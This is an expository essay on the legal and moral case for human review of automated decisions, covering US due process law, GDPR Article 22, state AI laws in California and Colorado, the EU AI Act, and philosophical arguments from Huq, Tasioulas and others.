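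The cost of appealing matters most for small claims. If an appeal takes two days of unpaid leave, a person may reasonably give up a $100 payment they were owed. The agency saves the cost of the review, and the claimant loses the money. If a program makes the same $100 mistake 10,000 times and each claimant reasonably decides not to appeal, they lose $1 million in total.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts weigh similar costs when they decide what procedure the government owes someone. In 1972 the Social Security Administration stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits based on written evidence. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court disagreed, because he could respond in writing beforehand, have a full hearing afterwards and receive back payments if he won.

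The Court said that three factors determine how much procedure is due:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of any additional safeguard
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require

This is close to the rule for selective review. The private interest corresponds to the harm H, the risk of error to p, the safeguard's value to the catch rate d, and the government's burden mostly to the cost c. Wrongful overrides appear only indirectly, through the safeguard's net value and the public's interest in not paying people who don't qualify. The Court did not say how to quantify these factors or weigh them against each other.

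The Court also had to consider what reversal rates showed. Officials hearing disability appeals had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that reached them, but only 3.3% of all the decisions at issue. Eldridge's side could cite the higher figure and the government the lower one, but the Court thought neither settled whether the process was fair. Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed decisions would have been more useful than either figure.

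The test judges a procedure by how it works in most cases. A system that errs on 1% of claims overall might err on 20% of claims from people with an unusual work history, and the average would give little reason to add a safeguard for them. The test also assumes that back payments can repair much of the damage. In a dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

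In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the law professor Jerry Mashaw objected that the Court had treated procedure almost entirely as a way to avoid mistakes and had neglected other reasons to give people a hearing, such as their dignity and equality. If those reasons create a right to a human decision, an agency can't deny that right just because the review costs more than it saves.

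Even on its own terms, the test can undervalue a hearing about an automated decision, because it weighs the hearing mainly by how much it helps people in their own cases. In the earlier example, a faulty rule wrongly stops 500 payments a month, and each wrong decision does $2,000 of harm. Correcting one claimant's case would avert $2,000 of harm, while changing the rule would avert $1 million every month.

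## What rights to human review does the law give?

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, an American court can order a hearing if the benefit justifies the cost, but nobody is entitled to a human decision as such. Lawmakers have created more specific rights, which take three forms. A right to contest lets the affected person take an automated decision to a human after it has gone against them. A right to opt out lets them refuse automated decision-making in advance. An exclusion bars an organisation from letting a machine decide alone, whether or not anyone objects.

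Contesting a decision adds a second decision-maker only for people who ask, while an exclusion adds one for everybody, provided that the human examines the case. Opting out adds no redundancy, because it replaces the machine with a person. If a machine errs on 3% of claims and officials err on 10%, a typical claimant who opts out more than triples their risk of a wrong decision. Opting out could still be a good choice for someone like Austin Fraase, who knows that his records get mixed up with his twin's.

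### Europe's ban on purely automated decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023) that this is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

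Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

When a law authorises the automation, Article 22 requires only that the law include "suitable measures" to protect people. A welfare claimant, who can't switch to another provider, may therefore have a weaker guarantee of human review than a bank's customer. The GDPR's preamble mentions human intervention as a safeguard in all three cases, but a preamble isn't binding by itself. Some countries have set their own limits. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated administrative decision only if a law allows it and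 the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may automate decisions. A company could then use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, someone could argue that automation isn't "necessary" in such a case. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention, so its main effect would be to move protection from before the decision to after it.

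### When a score counts as the decision

Under guidelines European regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

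*SCHUFA* concerned a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would have been unable to explain the score to the applicant, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to. A bank employee's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. But the Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is presumably covered, while one whose staff often reach a different result after reading the file may not be.

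### Other rules against letting the machine decide

Canada's federal government restricts automation according to how much harm a decision could do. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires departments to rate each system's impact on a scale from I to IV. At levels I and II, where effects are modest and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. This resembles selecting cases for review by their stakes, except that departments rate the whole system rather than each case. The directive is internal government policy, so it gives affected people weaker legal protection than a statute would.

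California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review, it forbids employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system, a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that purpose.

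Corroboration is a weaker check when the human uses the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because a scanner recorded long periods of inactivity. A manager can confirm the recommendation by finding those periods in the scanner log. If a colleague had been using the scanner under the wrong login, both checks would fail for the same reason, as they did when Michigan's investigators relied on the same averaged wages as the program. The law also permits witness interviews and personnel files as evidence, which could expose the error, but it doesn't require them.

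An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" whenever the employer used the system to assist in the decision. The signed law requires less of the reviewer, and only when the employer relies primarily on the system. It does not define what relying primarily means.

It does make that reliance harder to deny. Once someone shows that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer has to prove that it either didn't rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that a human corroborated the output, and give a contact who can answer questions. The labor commissioner can impose a $500 penalty per violation, and public prosecutors can sue. Employers and unions can agree to waive the requirements if their contract meets certain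 conditions.

### A judge with a risk score

American criminal courts have set a looser limit on relying on machines. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret.

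In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and held that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not determine whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. A judge who uses COMPAS must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report must also include a warning about the tool's limits, including that the scores describe groups of offenders, that the method is secret, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should.

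It is hard to tell whether a judge has complied. The judge in Loomis's case later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted that the score had not been decisive. But a judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, and may not know how much a score affected the sentence. The warnings don't include how COMPAS calculated a particular score, so neither the judge nor the defendant can check most of the calculation. In a concurring opinion, Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

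### Opting out in California

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology contain the clearest right to opt out. A business that uses such technology for significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare must tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them refuse it. Businesses that already use it for these decisions have to comply by 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the regulations apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers. They don't give a benefit claimant a right against a public agency.

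The regulations apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the test for human involvement quoted in Taft's *Reminder* (2026), the reviewer has to know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A bank whose loan officers meet all three conditions doesn't have to offer an opt-out.

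A business can also avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified human, which may be better for most people. Suppose the machine wrongly refuses 3% of good applicants. If they all appeal and the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, 1.2% of good applicants remain wrongly refused. An applicant who opts out gets a human decision, but no second check unless the business provides one. However, an appeal comes after the refusal, which may be too late if, for example, a flat has gone to someone else. Further exceptions to the opt-out cover some hiring decisions and some decisions about allocating work.

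### Explanations and the right to contest

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her finances inadequate. The credit company did not want to reveal how it had reached that result, claiming its method was a trade secret.

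The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually used. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it to work out what had gone wrong. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

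Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk. The right applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made using the system's output, but it doesn't give the person a right to a new decision.

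The United Kingdom has largely replaced the general ban with a right to contest. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 substituted Articles 22A to 22D for Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, so a disability benefits agency would have less freedom to automate than a lender.

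Under the British law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act doesn't fully define this, although organisations must consider how far profiling determined the result, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. These safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so a claimant loses the right to human review if the agency can persuade a court or regulator that someone was meaningfully involved in the original decision.

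### Colorado's commercially reasonable review

Colorado gives people a right to contest a decision even when a human originally made it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and loans. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a company isn't exempt merely because a human reviews each output.

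Under the state's November 2026 regulations, an output may count as influencing a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, or if the company uses it to filter the information the decision-maker considers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). A hiring manager who interviews only the top ten candidates on an automated ranking has probably relied on the ranking, even if they choose freely among the ten.

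When such a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it. The person may then ask for instructions on correcting false data and for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. They must also have enough information to understand the intended use of the technology's output, its limitations and the main factors behind it, and must not default to that output.

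A reviewer has to consider any primary evidence they have access to, such as an applicant's payslip that contradicts the income in a tenant-screening report, and not just look at the score again. But the right to correction covers only facts, so the company has no duty under it to correct an opinion, prediction or score.

The company must provide review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Applied strictly, this could deny review where a wrong decision seriously harms the applicant but costs the company nothing. For example, a lender might refuse a review to save $40, even though a wrongly rejected borrower could lose a house. Duane Morris (2026) describes August draft rules that would have addressed this. The company would have had to prove that review was unreasonable, and the assessment would have included the harm to the person, whether it was reversible, and the cost. Review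 would have been presumed reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

The August draft also went further than the statute on the reviewer's independence. Where feasible, the reviewer would not have been the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, and would have had protection from retaliation. The reviewer could not have used automated decision-making technology in the review. The company would have had 45 days to complete the review and would have paused the adverse outcome meanwhile, where possible. Colorado has since adopted final regulations, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that they allow a company to decline a review under certain conditions.

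Many high-stakes decisions fall outside the act. The act lists public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the Colorado Department of Law's view that it doesn't apply to state and local governments. The statute also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology and exempts most decisions by health insurers and healthcare providers that federal health privacy law covers. A state agency with a system like Michigan's would therefore probably be outside the act, both as a government body and because of the fraud-prevention exclusion. A health insurer that rejected claims as Cigna did would probably be outside it too.

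For now, even a company that the act clearly covers may not face a penalty. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so people can't sue under it. A court order of 27 April 2026, issued in a federal lawsuit brought by the AI company xAI, restricts that enforcement. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that the attorney general can't start enforcement or an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The order doesn't invalidate the law, and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that both sides agreed to the order.

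Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days after the regulations are adopted to file its request, though it may choose not to. If xAI files, a company that refuses a review in January 2027 could permanently escape enforcement for that refusal. Even after the restriction ends, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The act's budget is based on the work taking less than half of one full-time employee's time.

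### What the laws require of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight, but they don't give the affected person a right to it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although reviewers who know about it may still defer to the machine. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

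Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the main obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter and was also originally due to apply from August 2026. It may have little effect before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk classification.

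The following table compares what the rules require of the human. For the GDPR, it uses the regulators' 2018 guidelines.

| Rule | Competence | Information | Authority | Corroboration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competent to change the decision | All relevant data | Can change the decision | Not required |
| UK reform | Not specified | The person's representations | Must be able to respond to a challenge | Not required |
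| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained, and able to understand the system's limits | Enough to interpret the output | Can override or stop the system | Only for remote biometric identification |
| Canada, levels III and IV | Training required | Not specified in detail | Makes the final decision | Not required |
| *State v. Loomis* | A judge | A report with warnings about the score | Decides the sentence | Must give independent reasons |
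| California privacy regulations | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Can change the decision | Not required |
| California SB 947 | Not specified | The system's data or other evidence | Can prevent use of the output | Required, but may rely on the same data |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Trained | Available primary evidence and the main factors behind the output | Can approve, modify or override | Not required, but may not default to the output |

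Only the AI Act ever requires review by two people. Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition that searches a crowd for a wanted person. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second person adds less protection if both find the same blurred photograph hard to judge, or if one relies on the other's judgment.

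The Act requires separate verification but doesn't bar the second person from knowing what the first one decided. Its preamble suggests that recording the two verifications in the system's log could be enough. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in those settings may lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove the second check where people need it most.

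### Could a signature be enough?

The Cigna doctors who reportedly approved denials in 1.2 seconds had medical training and the authority to refuse. Their signatures would satisfy a rule that required only training and authority. They should not satisfy California's privacy regulations, Colorado's act or the European guidelines on Article 22, which also require the reviewer to consider relevant information or evidence. They should also fail Britain's requirement of meaningful involvement, though its wording leaves more for courts and regulators to decide.

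Canada's rule is easier to satisfy without meaningful review. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, but an official could formally do that by adopting every recommendation. A judge can also formally satisfy *Loomis* by adding independent reasons after seeing the score. SB 947 requires corroboration, so approving a decision without reading it would violate the rule, but a manager who reads the system's own faulty data could comply and still miss the error.

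The AI Act is harder to classify because Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. A provider could build a clear display and an override button, and the organisation could train its staff to use them, yet the staff might use neither the display nor the button. Organisations have to support their overseers and follow the provider's instructions, so they could break the rules by giving overseers more work than they can handle. But outside remote biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to examine each decision before it takes effect.

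Even under the stricter rules, an outsider needs evidence of what the reviewer did. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an October draft that presumed an output had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision matched it, though the company could rebut this presumption. The presumption would help someone obtain a review, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewer did the job properly, because a careful reviewer also accepts the machine's output when it is right.

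Colorado's August draft would have required more useful records. According to Duane Morris, companies would have had to keep the times of each review, the primary evidence available to the reviewer, and a written reason for the result. The response to the affected person would have had to give reasons specific to the evidence instead of repeating the system's general logic. Such records would expose a doctor who signed denials without reading the files, but would be less likely to expose one who opened every file, wrote a plausible sentence and agreed with the machine each time. To find that reviewer, someone would have to check a sample of the decisions against the right answers, and none of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

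## Does a person have a moral right to a human decision, even if the machine is more accurate?

A moral right to a human decision, unlike a legal right to human review, would not depend on what legislators had passed. An agency would have to respect it even when ignoring it gave somewhat better results overall, and a person could insist on a human decision without first showing that it would be more accurate. Even so, the most natural argument for such a right starts from the machine's mistakes.

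### The argument from error

When a machine makes a mistake about someone, that person seems to have a claim to a check that could find it. The law professor Aziz Huq tests this argument in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) on the case of Catherine Taylor, whose background report listed other people's convictions. Huq, who takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, says Taylor lost housing assistance because of the report, but the district court's account contradicts this.

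Huq writes about decisions by the state. People choose the data and goals of every automated system, so its decisions always involve some human judgement. He therefore thinks a right to a human decision is distinct only if it requires a person to exercise judgement after the machine has classified someone. He concludes that there is no general right of this kind.

Huq argues, in part, that a wrong decision does not always wrong the person who receives it. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, not certainty, so anyone who accepts them accepts that they will convict some innocent people. He thinks the state owes the population a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, but does not owe each person a correct result. In Taylor's case, he would ask whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made a mistake about her.

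Huq also doubts that human review would reduce errors. He cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool less accurate by overriding it. His main historical example is American sentencing, where federal judges had to follow guidelines that he treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

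This evidence is weaker than it looks for a case like Taylor's. The judges became less consistent with one another, but that does not show which sentences were wrong, and Huq concedes that a disparity alone does not prove a flaw. In addition, the probation officers were predicting behaviour, while the official who helped Taylor was checking a fact, which reviewers tend to do better.

Huq also objects that the wrong people may appeal. Alongside the Catherine Taylors there will be people he calls Elizabeth Taylors, who don't qualify but hope to persuade a human that they do. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to influence who appeals, and he doubts that an official can easily tell the two groups apart.

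Whether appeals then do harm depends on who appeals and how often the hearing officer is wrong. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the people wrongly refused appeal, as do a tenth of those rightly refused, so the officer sees 50 good claims and 90 bad ones. If the officer accepts 80% of the good claims and 10% of the bad ones, the appeals correct 40 errors and add 9. The officer would have to accept more than 44% of the bad claims before the appeals added more errors than they corrected. But some errors do far more harm than others. In a bail case, one mistaken release could lead to a serious violent crime.

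He also argues that an appeal is pointless when the law makes only a fixed set of facts relevant. A driver who breaks a 50-mile-an-hour limit can't escape the fine by showing that the road was empty, though that might work if the law only required people to drive reasonably. This is a good reply to someone who wants an exception to a rule, but it doesn't answer Taylor, who accepted that convictions mattered and denied that she had any.

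Finally, Huq thinks agencies should spend their money on testing and audits instead of reviewing cases one by one. In his view, correcting individual decisions may even delay a repair to the system that would help everyone with the same problem.

### A mistake that no average reveals

Some people, however, have a unique problem. Suppose a benefits system decides 10,000 claims and gets 1% of them wrong, which everyone regards as a good record. One mistake concerns a woman who grew up in foster care under another surname. Years ago, a clerk merged her record with a stranger's, and the system now refuses her claim because the stranger has savings.

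An audit of 300 random decisions has a 3% chance of including hers. If it does, her decision will probably be one of about three errors in the sample. The auditors expect that many from a system with a 1% error rate, so they will pass it. More training data would not help either, because her case does not fit any pattern the system could learn.

Accepting in advance that a system will make some mistakes is different from refusing to correct one that somebody can point to. A court that tolerates some risk of wrongful conviction should still listen to a prisoner who can prove he was in hospital on the night of the crime. Huq could say that a good system refused the woman and that she has no complaint. But if she can prove her case with one document and an hour of an official's time, it is hard to see how the agency's high average accuracy could justify refusing to look at it.

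Huq does consider a limited right of appeal for people who fall just on the wrong side of a system's threshold. The woman would not qualify for it, because the stranger has plenty of savings and the system therefore refuses her with very high confidence.

Her case supports a right to an effective check, which is less than a right to a human decision. She needs something that accepts her document, separates the two records and changes the result. Today that will often be a human official, because nobody designs software for a merged foster-care record. But a program that asked about former surnames might do it too, just as Tenant Tracker's second search cleared Catherine Taylor. If an automated appeal corrected more of these mistakes than a hearing officer did, accuracy would give her no reason to prefer the officer. Her case also doesn't show that a human should have decided her claim in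 the first place, since officials might have made more mistakes.

### Being heard

Other grounds for a right to a human decision do not depend on accuracy. Some people want their day in court even when they expect to lose, because they want to explain themselves to somebody. Huq doubts that taking part for its own sake is important enough to support a right. American criminal defendants may represent themselves or choose their own lawyer, even if this does not improve the result. Most leave the talking to a lawyer, so Huq thinks the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. But this example only concerns who speaks for the defendant, since a human judge listens in either case.

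Huq is more convincing when he questions whether human decisions are more dignified. A claimant may have to describe debts or an illness to a powerful stranger, who might dislike or look down on them. An impersonal program could spare people some of that. He mentions Woebot, an automated therapist whose users found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. For such people, a compulsory interview would be an extra burden. The interest in being heard is therefore a better reason to offer people a conversation than to require one.

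Huq also suggests that the wish for a human decision may be a matter of taste, and that today's children may find automated decisions ordinary. They may, but what people find humiliating always depends partly on custom, and officials still have a reason not to humiliate the people they deal with now.

Some people want a human to decide because a human might show mercy. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. But a person can have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to receive it. For example, a prisoner might have a right to apply for a pardon and have someone consider the application. The argument for a human decision is stronger for sentencing, where judges have some discretion, than for a benefit with fixed conditions.

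### Reasons and someone to answer for them

A person who loses a benefit or goes to prison usually wants to know why. Huq replies that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when police officers stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Where reasons matter, he thinks a system's designers have already supplied them by choosing its goal, its data and the features it considers.

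The designers' reasons can justify a rule without justifying its application to a particular person. They might explain why savings count against a claim, but not why the program treated the woman from foster care as having savings. She needs to know that to contest the refusal.

Tasioulas gives a fuller defence of human judges in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He asks what would be missing if an AI system replaced a judge and its decisions matched the law at least as well as the judge's. One opponent he discusses, the law professor Eugene Volokh, thinks nothing important would be missing. Volokh would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its written opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges.

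Tasioulas replies that a legal opinion should give the reasons that actually led to the decision. He describes an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. It was usually right, but for reasons unrelated to the animals. Similarly, the program Lex Machina predicts the results of American patent cases from details such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court used it to decide cases, another program could write a persuasive opinion for each result, and the losing side would receive an argument that had played no part in the decision. A language model that sets out its reasoning before it answers may come closer to what Tasioulas wants, but someone would still have to show that the reasoning produced the answer.

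Tasioulas also values answerability. A human judge commits to following the law, decides what it requires in a particular case, and takes responsibility for that decision. He thinks a losing party can value this even if they strongly disagree with the result. An AI system can't make such a commitment. Its designers are responsible for how it works in general, but none of them considered this defendant and decided on this sentence.

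As partial support, he reports a remark by the psychologist Mandeep Dhami that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even knowing that a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm. The remark shows that some people care about more than accuracy, but not how many do or how many extra errors they would accept.

Tasioulas's third value is reciprocity. Citizens use the law to guide their conduct, and judges use the same law to assess it. In a trial, the parties give reasons and the judge responds with reasons. Each side treats the other as someone who can understand a rule and choose to follow it. A machine that only produces correct results does not take part in this exchange.

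An obvious objection to Tasioulas's argument, which he attributes partly to Huq, is that it compares machines with ideal judges. Real judges can be opaque, may invent their reasons afterwards and are often hard to hold to account. Tasioulas answers that human judges at least have the possibility of doing better, and that this is worth something. But the Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial also had that possibility, and it does little for patients if an institution gives its staff no time to read a file or answer anybody.

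His argument therefore supports giving the affected person more than a human signature: someone who has considered the case, can give the actual reasons and will answer for them. This decision-maker need not make the first decision. If a program refuses a claim and a hearing officer then reconsiders the claim from the start, hears the claimant and writes a decision, the claimant gets much of what Tasioulas values.

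Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, does not claim that these values always outweigh accuracy. He contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient may care only that the diagnosis is right, whereas a defendant sentenced by a robot loses something important even if the sentence is less biased. Some benefit decisions, such as calculating someone's income, resemble diagnosis. Others, such as finding that someone committed fraud, are closer to sentencing because they involve an accusation of wrongdoing.

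### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a person deserves a decision from someone who understands what it will mean for their life and accepts responsibility for it, and that even a correct decision can lack this. Her examples are a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. She cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, although he rejects such a right.

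Susienka bases this on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply as human moral agents. A judge can recognise a defendant as an equal with some of the same vulnerabilities. A machine can produce the same sentence, but it has no life of its own to compare with the defendant's. Susienka thinks the duty is especially strong within existing relationships, such as those between doctors and patients or judges and defendants.

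Her argument allows for machine advice. A doctor could study a program's recommendation, agree with it, explain it to the patient and take responsibility for it. She objects to a doctor who merely reports the output. But she doubts that officials who can override a machine would do so often. She cites Karen Yeung's warning that such officials can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

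The affected person may never benefit from having a human feel the weight of the decision. A judge might agonise over a sentence in private and then announce it coldly. An official who decides hundreds of claims a week probably can't agonise over each one, and an agency would have trouble checking whether they did. The agency can check whether the official read the file, met the claimant and explained the result, so a workable right to a human decision would have to include those duties.

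A more serious objection is that concern for someone normally includes concern about getting their case right. Suppose two hospitals decide which patients will receive a treatment. In one, doctors feel how serious each decision is and wrongly refuse 4% of patients who need the treatment. In the other, a machine wrongly refuses 2%. A patient could reasonably think the second hospital takes better care of her. Susienka accepts that machine decisions may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have experienced biased treatment may prefer an AI judge. She would let public debate determine which decisions need a human.

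Susienka also worries about the people who stop making decisions. Officials who have to apply a law to real people may come to ask whether it is just, and citizens who leave such judgements to machines may feel less responsible for their society. Robodebt, which cut out the officers who might have noticed its faults, suggests the danger is real. But Huq argues that a benefit to the public is a poor basis for an individual right. If a country wants officials to keep questioning its laws, it can require that directly instead of relying on claimants to demand a human.

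### Individual treatment and due consideration

Another common complaint is that machines judge people by the groups they belong to. Susienka overstates this in writing that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". If 90% of patients with a certain test result have a disease, the next patient with that result has good reason to worry. Humans generalise too, and Huq points out that a machine can use detailed information about an individual while a human relies on statistics.

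He finds a more limited version of the complaint plausible. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, infers that the screen is probably blue. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue. The owner would have made the same inference whatever colour the screen was, but the friend's belief would probably have changed with the colour. If the screen was not blue, the owner was just unlucky, whereas the friend's mistake needs an explanation.

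The difference matters when a decision blames someone for a past act. Suppose 90% of people who ignore an agency's letters have committed fraud. If the agency treats silence as proof, an honest person whose letter went to an old address receives the same finding as a guilty one. Punishing people on this basis also does little to deter fraud, because the result depends on whether they answered, not on whether they committed fraud. Huq thinks the difference matters less for the state's current uses of machine learning, which mostly involve predictions. But it applies directly to Michigan's automatic fraud findings, which accused people of deceiving the state on purpose.

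The remedy is evidence about the individual, whether a person or a machine assesses it. A program that compared a claimant's payslips with her declarations would have such evidence, but an investigator who applied Michigan's rule about unanswered questionnaires would not.

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make high-stakes decisions owe duties of consideration to those they decide about. These duties concern what decision-makers have grounds to believe as well as how they act, and an opaque system can lead them to violate both. For example, a loan officer who refuses an applicant because of an unexplained score doesn't know which facts about the applicant lowered it, and so can't tell whether those facts were good reasons for the refusal.

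The strongest reply is that people sensibly rely on tools they don't understand. A doctor may trust a blood test without knowing its chemistry, because it has a good record. A score with an equally good record might give the loan officer adequate grounds to believe the applicant would default. But the record would not show whether the score left out something important about this applicant, such as a recent job offer, and due consideration requires some way to find out.

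Like the complaint about group statistics, this is mainly an argument about the quality of a decision. A system might meet the duty if it showed the officer which facts had counted and let the applicant add others, whereas an officer who refused him on a hunch would not. Due consideration gives people a claim against careless decisions, but it supports a human decision only where no available system can consider what is relevant.

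### A right to a better decision

Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the details for later work. The right would apply only where machines are suitable, so he excludes decisions with too little historical data and those with an ethical component.

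A right to a good system would have helped people in Michigan, where the fraud system could not assess intent. It would do less for the woman from foster care, because the system that refused her might meet every standard. Industry standards are also a weak test if the whole industry performs badly. A right to an effective appeal protects people against different faults, and an agency could grant both rights.

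In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports Huq's conclusion and argues that people should have a right to the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Overloaded agencies already treat people impersonally and can keep them waiting for years, so an automated system might not feel colder. He gives the example of eBay, where customers who have used the automated process for settling disputes between buyers and sellers are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute.

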